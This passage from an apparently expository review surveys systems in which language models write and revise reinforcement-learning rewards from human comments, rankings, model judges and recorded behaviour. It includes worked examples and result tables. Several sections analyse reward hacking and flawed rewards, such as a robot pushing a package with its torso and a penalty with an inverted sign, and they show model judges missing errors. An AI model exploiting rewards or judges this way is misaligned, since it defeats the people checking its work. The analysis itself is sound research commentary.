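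Removing grounding from the system lowered the average rating for comments that depended on context from 80 to 68, and the share of those comments that left people more satisfied from 85% to 70%. Removing staging lowered ratings by 22% overall. The review questions helped with most kinds of comment but not with corrections, where Srivastava and colleagues think the questions were a distraction.

ROSETTA also got better ratings than Eureka and Text2Reward when a comment changed the task, but the three were rated about the same when a comment only corrected how the robot did the same task. This fits the purpose of the two older systems, which improve a reward for a fixed goal over several rounds. Here each had one round per comment, so the comparison shows how well they adapt immediately but gives little evidence of how well they could do with more rounds.

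Srivastava and colleagues trained policies in simulation from four sequences of two comments about stacking cubes, then tested them on a real robot arm, using a camera to track the cubes. The robot succeeded 72.5% of the time after the first comment and 80% after the second. These policies used the ready-made skills, so the trial did not test whether finer movements learned from generated rewards would work on a real arm.

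### When the measures disagree

High success with low satisfaction usually means that the comment wasn't reflected in the code. If the comment's wording is unusual, the model may return the previous reward almost unchanged. The policy can already earn that reward, so it succeeds, but the person sees the same behaviour again. This explains why the success rate was higher in the test without grounding than with the full system. Grounding would seem harmful if judged by success rate alone.

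The opposite also happened. One person asked the robot to push a ball to a place on the table beside a bin instead of picking it up. Some of the resulting policies had high success rates because they picked up the ball and put it in the right place. The person chose a policy that gently nudged the ball towards the bin but never got it to the right place, so its success rate was zero. This person cared more about pushing than about the final position, but didn't say so in the comment. The code also set one exact target point, because a point is usually easier to learn than a region, but this point was hard to reach by pushing. The code did penalize the robot for opening its gripper, which it had to do to pick up the ball, but the bonus for success outweighed the penalty.

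Only 66% of the policies that people chose had the highest success rate among the options, and 27% had a success rate below one half. If ROSETTA had selected policies automatically by success rate, it would have chosen a different policy from the person about a third of the time.

### "Too fast": when a penalty makes a robot stand still

Even a clear comment can produce a reward that trains badly. When one person complained that a robot was much too fast, Srivastava and colleagues' system added code that amounts to this:

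```python
speed = norm(state[:, 7:10])   # size of the velocity
over = speed > 0.02
reward -= 0.5 * over
```

The reward drops by 0.5 on every step where the speed is above 0.02 metres per second. This is a reasonable reading of the comment, but whether it produces a slow robot depends on the rest of the reward.

Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps, the only other reward is a single bonus of 10 for moving a ball to its target, and there is no discounting. (The numbers 10 and 50 are for illustration.) Then the possible behaviours earn:

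| Behaviour | Penalty | Bonus | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish after 12 fast steps | −6 | 10 | 4 |
| Finish after 30 fast steps | −15 | 10 | −5 |
| Move fast for 50 steps without finishing | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| Finish slowly | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Finishing slowly gets the highest reward, as the person wanted, but it may be impossible. At 20 steps a second, an episode lasts 2.5 seconds, and a ball that keeps to the limit travels at most 5 centimetres. If the target is further away, the robot has to break the limit or fail. Finishing fast gets a higher reward than standing still only if it takes fewer than 20 fast steps, because the penalties for 20 fast steps cancel out the bonus.

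The position is worse early in training, when most attempts fail. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, takes k fast steps, and has bonus B and penalty c per step, trying is better than standing still only when

pB − ck > 0, or k < pB / c

With p = 0.2, the limit is 4 steps instead of 20, so a learner that has not yet mastered the task can learn to stop moving before it learns that finishing is worthwhile. Discounting has a similar effect because the penalties come before the bonus. With certain success and a discount factor of 0.99, finishing is worthwhile only if it takes at most 18 fast steps. With a discount factor of 0.85, which Xie and colleagues used for some of their ManiSkill training, the limit is 8.

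A reward for getting closer to the target helps less than one might expect. ROSETTA's prompt suggests 1 − tanh(distance) as this reward, which gives 0.71 per step when the ball is 0.3 metres from its target and 1 when it is at the target. The difference of 0.29 per step is less than the penalty for moving fast, although the ball keeps receiving it after it arrives.

The same penalty can also be too weak. Sample code in ROSETTA's prompt adds the success bonus on every step where the success test is true. Unless the episode ends at the first success, a robot that moves fast for 20 steps and then leaves the ball on its target for 30 earns 300 − 10 = 290, while one that obeys the limit and arrives after 45 steps earns 50. A reader would still see the penalty in the code, but it gives the robot no incentive to slow down.

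Srivastava and colleagues warn in one review question that too harsh a penalty will stop the robot, and in another they ask for a fixed speed limit instead of a reward that keeps rising as the robot slows down. They don't tell the model in these prompts to compare the total penalty with the bonus, although that comparison needs only a few numbers from the code.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward with a related flaw. A language model wrote a reward for walking that was highest at a speed of 1 metre per second and a height of 1.2 metres, so it penalised walking faster or standing taller, though the task allowed both. It also rewarded the robot for not walking. The robot learned more slowly from it than from a simple reward for keeping the torso upright. The reward was a first draft, and nobody had commented on it or revised it after training.

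### Comments about how to carry out a long task

ROSETTA banned requests about earlier events because the reward function in its short tasks reads only the current state. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of asking the gripper to pause two centimetres above a ball and then continue. A gripper that has already paused there gets the same reward as one that has just arrived, and the most successful agents paused and never moved again.

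Long tasks often involve requests of this kind, such as finishing one job before starting another. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, address them with a system called L2HR. Their agents have two policies. A high-level policy chooses a subtask, such as delivering an egg, and a low-level policy carries it out. A language model writes a reward for each:

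r_H(o⁻, s, o) and r_L(s, o, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, o is the current subtask and o⁻ is the previous one. The high-level reward depends on both o and o⁻, so it can encourage the agent to choose a different type of object from last time. The low-level reward depends on o, so it can penalise going near a stool only while the agent is fetching an egg. An ordinary reward, r(s, a), has neither input, so it must give an action in a given state the same value whatever history led there. An engineer could add the missing history to the state, but would have to know in advance which parts of it people will care about.

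The generated rewards are added to an existing reward for completing the task. The model writes several versions, and the system keeps those whose policies still complete it. Qian and colleagues compared this with having the model write a single ordinary reward for the same requests, which they also used to train two-level agents. The table gives the share of policies that achieved the best possible total score, counting only those that completed the task:

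| Environment | Main request | Ordinary reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Deliver all supplies of one type before switching | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR, a simulated home | Alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | Chop vegetables in a given order | 10% | 92.9% |

In Rescue World, the model tried to write an ordinary reward anyway and invented a variable to record the last type of object delivered. In the kitchen, an ordinary reward could have expressed the request, since the state shows which vegetables the agent has already chopped. But the code had to work out from coordinates which vegetable the agent was cutting, and only one attempt got this right. Giving the model a name for each subtask made the code much easier to write.

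Thirty people, split between Rescue World and the kitchen, then watched videos and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the requests. For delivering one type at a time, agents with two-level rewards averaged 4.76, compared with 2.42 for the others. For the chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. Both kinds of agent got similar ratings for avoiding danger zones while carrying supplies, as one would expect, because the state shows whether the agent is carrying something.

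The model received all these requests as clear instructions before training, and those for the two-level rewards were already divided into high-level and low-level parts. Comments from people who have just watched a video would first need something like ROSETTA's grounding step.

### Behaviour that is easier to recognise than to describe

A user can ask for a trot in one word, but a reward for trotting has to specify which legs move together and when. A four-legged robot rewarded for moving forward might pull itself along with its front legs and drag the back ones. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) built a system for such requests, in which the user describes the behaviour once. After each round of policy training, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model that can watch video, comments in place of a person on what the robot did and how it differs from the request.

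ROOT keeps every attempt in a tree. Each entry holds the reward code, the trained policy, the change the system was testing, the training statistics and the remarks on the video. Before the next attempt, one language model proposes a change, another criticises the proposal, and a third selects which earlier reward to modify and how. If a change makes the behaviour worse, the system can return to an older version. ROSETTA, by contrast, builds each reward on the previous one, which is how the apple error passed into later rewards.

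Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven tasks, including a trot, a canter and a sideways crab walk. They scored most of the gaits by which feet touched the ground together. On the trot, ROOT scored 86.8%, compared with 79.6% for Eureka. On the canter, ROOT scored 70.5%, compared with 67.8% for Text2Reward and 0.8% for Eureka. Text2Reward did better on the crab walk, scoring 65.2% to ROOT's 47.7%. When people compared behaviours on three of the gaits, they preferred ROOT's to those of the other methods, taken together, 51% to 63% of the time, so its advantage was small on at least one gait.

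The average score on three gaits fell from 51% to 11% when the system had no access to its earlier attempts, and to 2% when it had no access to the remarks on the videos either. But each result comes from one selected policy, and repeating the search might produce a better or worse one.

A panel of three other video models also rated the behaviours from 1 to 5. ROOT averaged 4.14, and the best competing method averaged 3.56. But the panel gave a policy from another method, LAPP, 3.94 for trotting, even though it scored 0% on the measure of trotting. A model judge can evidently give steady forward movement a high rating when the gait is wrong, and the remarks that guide ROOT's search come from the same kind of model. Sadikoglu and colleagues therefore interpreted the panel's ratings alongside the foot contacts and the human comparisons. They also ran the trotting policy on a real robot, a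 Unitree Go2, which kept its diagonal pairs of legs moving together.

### Turning comments into labels instead of code

Comments can guide training without any reward code. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues built a system in which a language model reads a comment and a record of the agent's behaviour, then lists particular states and labels each as good or bad. These labels train a separate reward model. The researchers chose this approach partly because generated code can be wrong or unreliable.

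They tested it with 26 people on a grid where an agent had to follow a path that only the people could see. The grid contained landmarks such as a clock and a chair, so a person could tell the agent to go above the clock, and the model would label that square as good. The system estimates the probability that each square lies on the path. The estimate starts at 0.5, rises to 0.75 after one good label and returns to 0.5 if a bad label follows. The agent then takes the route whose estimates have the highest total.

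At first, many comments were useless to the model because they mentioned the invisible path or earlier attempts. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then gave people two short paragraphs of advice, which told them to judge each attempt by itself and refer to landmarks or step numbers. Label accuracy rose by 19.1%. After four comments, 25.5% of the agents followed the path perfectly, compared with none when people had no advice or only chose between two routes. Agents that received the true reward for every square they visited followed it perfectly 25% of the time. Comments could match the true reward here because they also covered squares the agent had not yet visited.

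ROSETTA leaves interpretation to the system, while this experiment had the person do some of it. The advice was easy to follow, but it ruled out comparisons with earlier attempts, which people naturally make.

When a task has too many states for a table, the reward model is a neural network. On the Rubik's cube, ten comments were enough for the agent to make an orange X. Ten preferences brought no real improvement, and an agent trained on a hand-written reward got stuck with three of the X's five squares correct. A person could then point to the corner that was still red, while the hand-written reward stayed the same.

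A wrong label affects the reward model less directly than a wrong line affects reward code, because other labels can outweigh it. But a wrong label is harder to correct, because a person can check the list of labels but has to retrain the network to see what removing one changes.

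## Using rankings of behaviour to choose and revise rewards

Ranking behaviours is easier for people than commenting on them. Someone who watches six videos of a jumping robot can often pick the best one without being able to say what makes a jump look human. But a neural reward model fitted to such judgments starts with no information about the task, and Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *ICPL* that even a reward for pressing a button can take more than 10,000 comparisons. Rewards written as code can be improved with fewer comparisons. The judgments are used to choose which programs to keep, and a language model proposes better ones based on the winning and losing programs.

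### The best and worst of six

ICPL, which Yu, Tan and colleagues first posted in 2024, stands for In-Context Preference Learning. The preferences reach the language model only through its prompt, or context, and nobody trains a reward model on them. A search goes like this:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the environment's code, as in Eureka, and writes reward functions until six of them run.
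2. PPO trains a policy on each function, and the system makes a video of each trained policy.
3. A person picks the best video and then the worst.
4. The next prompt contains the reward functions behind both videos, labelled good and bad, with the values that each component took during training. It also contains the training records of all earlier winners and a description, by a second language model, of what changed from each winner to the next.
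5. GPT-4 writes six new functions, with instructions to build on the good one and not on the bad one.

After five rounds, the person compares the five winners and picks one of them.

The number of comparisons follows from these steps. Finding the best of K videos takes K − 1 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one video. Finding the worst of the remaining K − 1 takes K − 2. With N rounds and a final contest among N winners, the total is

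Q = N × [(K − 1) + (K − 2)] + (N − 1) = (K − 1) × 2N − 1

For K = 6 and N = 5, this gives 5 × 9 + 4 = 49.

These comparisons give the model very little information. A person picking the best and worst of six videos has 30 possible answers, so each round's choice carries just under 5 bits. GPT-4 writes new code after each of the first four rounds only, so it gets at most about 20 bits from the person in a whole search. Any other information it uses has to come from the task description, the code, the training records and what it already knows.

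### Results with a simulated rater

Yu, Tan and colleagues tested ICPL on the nine Isaac Gym tasks from the Eureka paper. In most of these experiments, a program replaced the person and picked the policies with the highest and lowest benchmark scores. They compared ICPL with PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF, which all fit a neural reward model to preferences. A program also supplied the preferences for these methods, using the hand-written dense rewards.

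Every method got full marks on the two easiest tasks. The table shows the other seven, with the best result of the three older methods in the first two columns. "No feedback" means GPT-4 wrote 30 functions from the first prompt alone. Higher scores are better, and 0 is perfect for the quadcopter and the walking robot.

| Task | Neural reward model, 49 comparisons | Neural reward model, 15,000 comparisons | No feedback | ICPL, 49 comparisons | Eureka |
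|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.90 | −0.23 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.023 |
| Four-legged robot following commands | −1.34 | −0.73 | −0.016 | −0.007 | −0.003 |
| Ant, running | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 10.86 |
| Humanoid, running | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 9.06 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shadow hand, turning an object | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 11.53 |
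| Allegro hand, turning an object | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 25.25 |

ICPL did better with 49 comparisons than the neural reward models with 15,000, and Yu, Tan and colleagues conclude that it cuts human effort at least 30-fold. But GPT-4 also beat those models on all seven tasks with no feedback. Most of ICPL's lead therefore comes from GPT-4's ability to write a sensible reward from a task description and some code. The preferences account only for the difference between "No feedback" and ICPL. That difference is substantial for the ant and the Shadow hand, and small or absent for the cabinet and the Allegro hand.

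The table also reports maximum scores. A policy's score is the highest it reached at any checkpoint in training, a search's score is that of its best policy, and the table gives the best of five searches. Each ICPL figure is therefore the best of 150 policies, while each figure for a neural reward model is the best of five. Yu, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure reflects the strongest candidate, and report that ICPL's average across rounds was still better than the older methods' scores. A single search is likely to score lower than the table shows.

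The simulated rater and Eureka both pick winners by benchmark score, so ICPL and Eureka performed about equally here, as expected. The main difference is that Eureka's prompt includes the score, while ICPL's includes only which function did better.

It is unclear whether the bad example helps. Yu, Tan and colleagues removed both the bad example and the history of earlier winners from the prompt. The results for the ant, the quadcopter and both hands were about the same or slightly better, while the cabinet score fell from 1.00 to 0.51. Scores varied so much between searches that neither the slight improvements nor the drop is strong evidence.

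### Real volunteers

Seven volunteers who had never seen these tasks then took the program's place, five of them on Isaac Gym tasks. Yu, Tan and colleagues left out three tasks that GPT-4 could solve without feedback. They also left out the four-legged robot because people couldn't tell from a video whether it was following its commands. Each search took two to three days because the volunteers had to wait for six policies to train before every choice.

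Compared with no feedback, the simulated rater had improved scores on the remaining five tasks by an average of 27%. The volunteers improved them by about 18%:

| Task | Simulated rater | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 52% | 55% |
| Ant | 29% | 19% |
| Humanoid | 11% | 1% |
| Shadow hand | 40% | 13% |
| Allegro hand | 5% | 1% |

Most of the volunteers' average gain comes from the quadcopter task. Its score improved by 55%, from −0.041 to −0.018, but the standard deviation between searches was about 0.3. The other four tasks improved by an average of only 9%. The volunteers' searches also used GPT-4o, while the searches without feedback used the older GPT-4, so some of the gain may have come from the newer model. There is therefore only weak evidence that real people's rankings improve the code on tasks that already have a good benchmark score.

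An appendix to the 2025 version of *ICPL* describes one volunteer's choices in the humanoid task. The first six policies had benchmark scores of 0.6, 2.7, 4.5, 0.2, 2.5 and 5.9, which the volunteer could not see. The volunteer ruled out the two lowest-scoring policies, whose robots mostly spun around, and correctly judged two others to be slow. But the two fastest robots ran in slightly different directions, which made their speeds hard to compare, and the volunteer chose the one that scored 4.5 instead of the one that scored 5.9. Despite this mistake, the final winner scored 7.0.

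The code behind that first choice also had a fault that nobody could have seen in a video. It was supposed to penalise force, awkward poses and large actions. For each, it subtracted 0.01 × exp(−amount), which is largest when the amount is zero, so it penalised gentle movement instead. The three terms together could subtract at most 0.03, too little to affect the running much. GPT-4o never corrected the sign, and in the third round it doubled the three weights to strengthen the penalties.

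Rankings were more useful for making a humanoid jump like a person, a task without a benchmark score. Most policies lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which gets the robot off the ground but doesn't look human. A program that measured height would have accepted this. In the first round, the volunteer chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, even though it never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds (this search had one more than usual), the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping.

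Yu, Tan and colleagues then showed 20 other people this jump and the best jump from GPT-4o without feedback, which a volunteer had picked from five sets of 36 candidates. Seventeen of the 20 preferred ICPL's jump. If they had chosen at random, 17 or more would have picked ICPL's jump about once in 800 trials. Everyone saw the same two policies, so the vote shows that this jump was better, but not how often ICPL would produce one like it.

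### REvolve: keeping a population of rewards

ICPL builds each round on one winner, so the outcome depends on how varied the first functions are. Yu, Tan and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) keeps a population of reward functions, divided into 13 groups. Each generation, GPT-4 writes 16 new functions, about half by mutation, which changes one component of an existing function, and the rest by crossover, which combines the best components of two. Functions with higher fitness are more likely to become parents. A new function joins its group if its fitness is at least the group's average, and functions occasionally move between groups. A runner-up that Eureka would have discarded can therefore pass on a good component later.

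The fitness scores come from people, who watch pairs of videos lasting 30 to 40 seconds and choose the better one or declare a tie. The Elo system, best known from chess, converts these choices into ratings. Every policy starts at 1500. When policy A meets policy B, A's expected result is

E_A = 1 / [1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A) / 400)]

where σ_A and σ_B are the two ratings. A's rating then changes by 32 × (result − E_A), with a result of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between two policies rated 1500, the winner gains 16 points. A policy rated 1400 that beats one rated 1600 gains 24. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale, but it gives one number to a whole policy and needs no neural network.

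People also tick boxes to show which aspects of the behaviour were good and which need improvement. A template turns the ticks into sentences for GPT-4's prompt, so the model gets some reasons along with the result. This takes more human work than ICPL. Ten people each judged 20 pairs per generation, for a total of 1,400 pairs over the seven generations of a search.

Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on driving a car through a simulated neighbourhood, making a humanoid run, and opening a door with a robot hand. They gave Eureka the same kind of human feedback. They also ran automatic versions of both systems, which used a hand-written fitness formula and training statistics instead of people. A new group of people then compared the best policies from each method, with these Elo ratings:

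| Method | Driving | Humanoid | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback raised Eureka's ratings by 79 to 123 points and REvolve's by 46 to 72. When both systems used human feedback, REvolve led Eureka by 76, 29 and 72 points. By the Elo formula, a 76-point lead means people would prefer REvolve's policy about 61% of the time, and the 29-point lead, on the humanoid, means 54%. Adding human feedback therefore made much more difference on the humanoid than keeping a population did.

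The searches with human feedback also scored better on the hand-written fitness formula, although only the automatic searches had used it to select rewards. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the automatic feedback contained too little information in the humanoid and hand tasks, where it covered only speed or the number of steps to success. They ran each search only twice because one generation of the driving task took about 50 hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

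Hazra and colleagues also trained new driving policies with the winning reward in two other simulated places. In a new landscape with similar traffic, the car drove for an average of 1,146 of 1,500 steps before a collision or another failure, compared with 759 for Eureka's reward and 710 for the expert's. In the other, which had heavier traffic, it lasted 135 of 1,000 steps, while a human driver completed the course. They think the policy's vision network sometimes missed oncoming cars, a problem that a better reward would not have fixed.

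### Refitting the numbers in the code

ICPL and REvolve let the language model choose the constants in the code, and it may do this less well than it writes the rest. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) generated many rewards for a racing game and measured how closely each agreed with the best one. When they tuned only the weights of the components, the average correlation rose to nearly 1, which means the model had repeatedly been writing much the same reward with different weights.

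Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R**, therefore separated designing the reward's structure from setting its numbers. (R* is the system's name here, not the best reward in the reward design problem.) A language model evolves the structure by mutation, and the system swaps whole modules between reward functions. The system then sets the numbers from preferences between short segments of recorded behaviour, a step Li and colleagues call preference learning. The standard loss for this step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the preferred segment, with the rewards coming from the code instead of a neural network.

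An example with made-up numbers shows how such a fit works. Suppose the reward is progress minus w times the number of collisions, and w is 0.5. Segment 1 has progress of 4 and one collision, and segment 2 has progress of 3 and no collisions. Segment 2 is labelled as better.

| | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for segment 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Reward for segment 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Predicted probability that segment 2 is better | 38% | 73% |
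| Loss | 0.97 | 0.31 |

The fit raises w because that lowers the loss. If this were the only pair, w would grow without limit, but other pairs, in which the better segment had more progress and also more collisions, keep it finite. The result is still a short program with a readable weight for collisions. But the fit can't add terms that the code leaves out, so if the reward had no term for collisions, no set of labels could create one.

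In R*, the labels come from programs rather than people. The language model writes several of these programs, called critics, which compare two segments and vote. The method uses a label only if at least three of five critics agree. If every critic had to choose one of the two segments, at least three would always agree, so this rule can exclude labels only if critics may also abstain or call a tie.

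Voting helps most when the critics make different mistakes. If five critics are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote will be right 84% of the time. Critics from the same language model probably share some misunderstandings of the task, and voting can't correct those.

On eight robot manipulation tasks, agents learned faster and reached higher final success with R*'s rewards than with Eureka's. An earlier system, described in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024), adjusted the reward's constants during policy training whenever the reward and the language model ranked attempts differently. When Text2Reward wrote the first draft of the reward, these adjustments consistently improved final performance compared with fixed constants. In a peg-insertion task, for example, the system increased the weight on aligning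 the peg with the hole.

### A model that watches the robot

A vision-language model can evaluate images of the robot as well as the simulator state to which critics written as programs are limited. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to both write and evaluate reward code. Their system, RDA, splits an instruction into subtasks and writes a reward component for each. After policy training, GPT-5 evaluates images from several attempts, using the reward code and the value of each component at each step. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score in writing. The reward with the highest average score goes into the next round, where the explanations are used to revise it.

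In one task, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Under an early policy, the humanoid moved the package to the target by leaning on it with its torso, so the success rate would not have revealed the problem. GPT-5 gave the subtask of placing both hands on the package a score of 0.5, noting that the hand-contact component was only 0.14 at one point. It then added a term equal to the smaller of the two hands' contact values and multiplied the pushing reward by that term. The term is zero unless both hands touch the package, so pushing with the torso alone no longer earned the pushing reward. Using the average of the two values would still have given half the reward for contact with one hand.

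Lee and colleagues measured alignment, or how well the behaviour followed the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the package task, RDA's policies already succeeded every time when their alignment was 0.30. Later rounds raised alignment to 0.68, while Eureka's rewards reached 0.28. Across four HumanoidBench tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 for alignment and Eureka averaged 0.47, though Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. The alignment gap was much smaller on 12 shorter ManiSkill tasks, where RDA scored 0.95 and Eureka 0.87. Both systems used GPT-5 and the same amount of training.

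On two tasks, adding the judge's analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the tasks into subtasks raised alignment only to 0.84, but increased the success rate from 0.83 to 1.

These alignment scores come from another model, GPT-4.1, which rated videos from 1 to 5. RDA's policies scored well with this second judge, but GPT-4.1 and RDA's own judge come from the same company and may miss the same errors. RDA's judge also depends partly on the reward it is judging, because it is prompted to describe the behaviour from the images and then classify success using the reward values. If a contact component of the reward read the wrong sensor, its values could lead the judge to misclassify the behaviour.

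People still have to write the instruction before RDA starts. HumanoidBench has no written task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them, including the requirement to stand behind the package and stay in contact with it. RDA could then enforce these details, but nobody corrected the judge during the search.

### How far a model judge agrees with people

In the Gran Turismo study, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues asked for a driver that wins races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship, a goal with no obvious score. In each round, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, a filter removed five, and the system trained an agent on each of the other five. GPT-4.1 then judged all ten pairs of agents, using video and a record of the car's state and actions, and a Bradley–Terry model turned its choices into a ranking. The study also compared this judge with people.

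Ten people who knew the game judged a sample of the same pairs from video alone, and they agreed with each other 79% of the time. The model judge's choices matched theirs 74% of the time when it had both the video and the recorded numbers, 71% with the numbers alone and 63% with the video alone, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge came close to human agreement mainly because it had the recorded numbers, so it might do much worse without them.

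The judge replaced people only in choosing the best agent. After each round, one of the researchers watched that agent and wrote comments for the next prompt. To test how much these comments mattered, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues ran each of three versions of the system ten times. They called a final agent valid if it spent no more time off the track or touching other cars than the worst of five agents trained with the reward for GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent.

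| Version | Who chose the best agent | Who wrote comments | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Model judge | A person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round | No choice needed | A person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human comments | Model judge | A language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Removing the choice among candidates reduced the number of valid agents by two, and removing the person's comments reduced it by seven. The agents trained without human comments could be fast, but most of them probably failed by hitting other cars or leaving the track too often. A model judge can pick the most sportsmanlike of five agents without detecting that all five drive badly, because a ranking only compares the candidates with each other. The person who wrote the comments could point out that even the best agent was hitting other cars.

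## Testing a reward on recorded behaviour before training

Training policies takes most of the compute in automated reward writing. Running a reward function on recorded behaviour takes far less, and it can reveal faults before any training. A program passes each recorded step to the function and adds up the rewards. If a recording of bad behaviour gets a higher total than one of good behaviour, the function needs changing.

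Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which recording in each pair is better, and a program compares the same pairs by return:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward ranks as equal, and Y₀ those that only the person ranks as equal. The score runs from −1 to 1. A reward that ranks five pairs out of six in the same order as the person and reverses the other scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

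Calculating the coefficient does not require a reference reward. In a small study, 11 practitioners chose among reward functions for the grid with food and water from *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. They picked a reward that trained a good policy 41% more often when they saw the coefficient than when they saw only the functions. Nine of the 11 preferred to have the coefficient.

### CARD: comparing successes with failures

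CARD, an early system that screens rewards in this way, uses the agent's own attempts as recordings. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024; journal version 2025), Sun, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write a reward function, trained a policy on it, and recorded 100 of the policy's attempts, noting which succeeded. After GPT-4 revised the function, CARD scored the recordings with the new version and compared successful attempts with failed ones. If the successful attempt received more reward per step in over 80% of the comparisons, CARD trained a new policy. Otherwise it skipped training and sent GPT-4 the percentage, along with step-by-step details of two attempts.

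CARD compares average reward per step because episodes often end at success, which makes successful attempts short. Suppose a success takes 20 steps at an average reward of 0.7, and a failure lasts 200 steps at 0.5. Averaging ranks the success higher, as it should, but the failure has the higher total, 100 to 14. Policy training maximises the total (with some discounting), so a reward can pass CARD's check and still give an agent more reward for staying near the goal than for reaching it.

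The experiments used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on six tasks from Meta-World and six from ManiSkill2. CARD did about as well as the expert-written rewards or better on 10 of the 12 tasks, and clearly better on three. It matched or beat Eureka and Text2Reward on all 12. It used about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka.

Little of that saving comes from testing rewards on the recordings. CARD generates one function per round, compared with Eureka's 16. CARD also ran only two rounds of revision and applied the check only in the second, so the check could save at most one training run. The check's clearest benefit was better feedback. On a door-unlocking task, GPT-4's first revision, based on training results, made no difference. After feedback about the ranking, GPT-4 added a large reward for completing the task, and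 the success rate rose considerably.

### PROF: one expert recording and many imperfect ones

The check matters more in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed collection of recordings and can't try anything out. Nobody can measure a success rate there, so Eureka's way of choosing a winner is unavailable. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, had GPT-4o write five reward functions from a description of the task and scored each one on three kinds of recording: one expert recording, a large set of unlabelled recordings, and 10,000 copies of the expert recording with random noise added to the states and actions. The score, which they call the dominance score, is

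S = ½ × (share of unlabelled recordings with return ≤ λ + share of noisy copies with return < λ)

The threshold λ is the expert's return plus a 1% tolerance, because the unlabelled set may contain other expert behaviour. If 90% of the unlabelled recordings and 99% of the noisy copies fall below the threshold, the score is 0.945. Scoring a function takes a few minutes at most. GPT-4o then compares the best and worst functions, explains why one is better, suggests improvements and writes five new versions. At the end, the highest-scoring function labels every recorded step with a reward, and an offline learning algorithm trains a policy on the labelled data.

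The noisy copies are a fairly weak test. Each step gets its own random error, which makes the copies jerkier than any real motion, so a reward that only penalised sudden changes could rank them below the original.

Sun and colleagues tested PROF on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. They hid the original rewards and treated the best recording in each dataset as the expert's. The table compares total scores after different numbers of revision rounds with those of the same algorithm trained on the original rewards.

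| Tasks | Original rewards | No revision | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping (9 datasets) | 692.4 | 686.4 | 724.8 | 719.1 | 700.0 |
| Walking through mazes (6 datasets) | 378.0 | 397.8 | 405.8 | 409.4 | 404.4 |
| Using a robot hand (8 datasets) | 116.4 | 129.2 | 124.4 | 150.1 | 130.6 |

PROF's best totals are higher than those for the original rewards in every row. SEABO, a method that rewards closeness to the expert recording, has lower totals than PROF's best on running (713.3) and the mazes (400.8), but not on the hand tasks (153.6). Sun and colleagues report an average improvement of 102% on the hand tasks, but half of that comes from one dataset, in which the score rose from 0.1 to 0.5 on a scale where an expert gets about 100.

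The last column shows the limits of the check. PROF keeps every function it has written and picks the one with the highest dominance score, so the chosen function's score can't fall from one round to the next. But the policies got worse in the third round on all three groups of tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest that further revision adds little information and may introduce reward hacking. Their main results use the numbers of rounds that worked best, which were one for running and two for the other tasks. A user without access to the environment couldn't tell when to stop revising.

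### GRACE: working out the goal from recordings alone

CARD and PROF both give the language model a written task description. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model could recover the reward from expert behaviour without that description. The usual methods for recovering a reward from behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning, fit a neural network. GRACE instead searches for a Python program that gives high values to the expert's states and low values to others.

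The search starts with a few expert recordings and a few from an agent acting at random. A language model reads some of them and writes an initial set of reward functions, and GRACE rates each function r by its fitness:

f(r) = E_expert[ log D(s) ] + E_other[ log(1 − D(s)) ]

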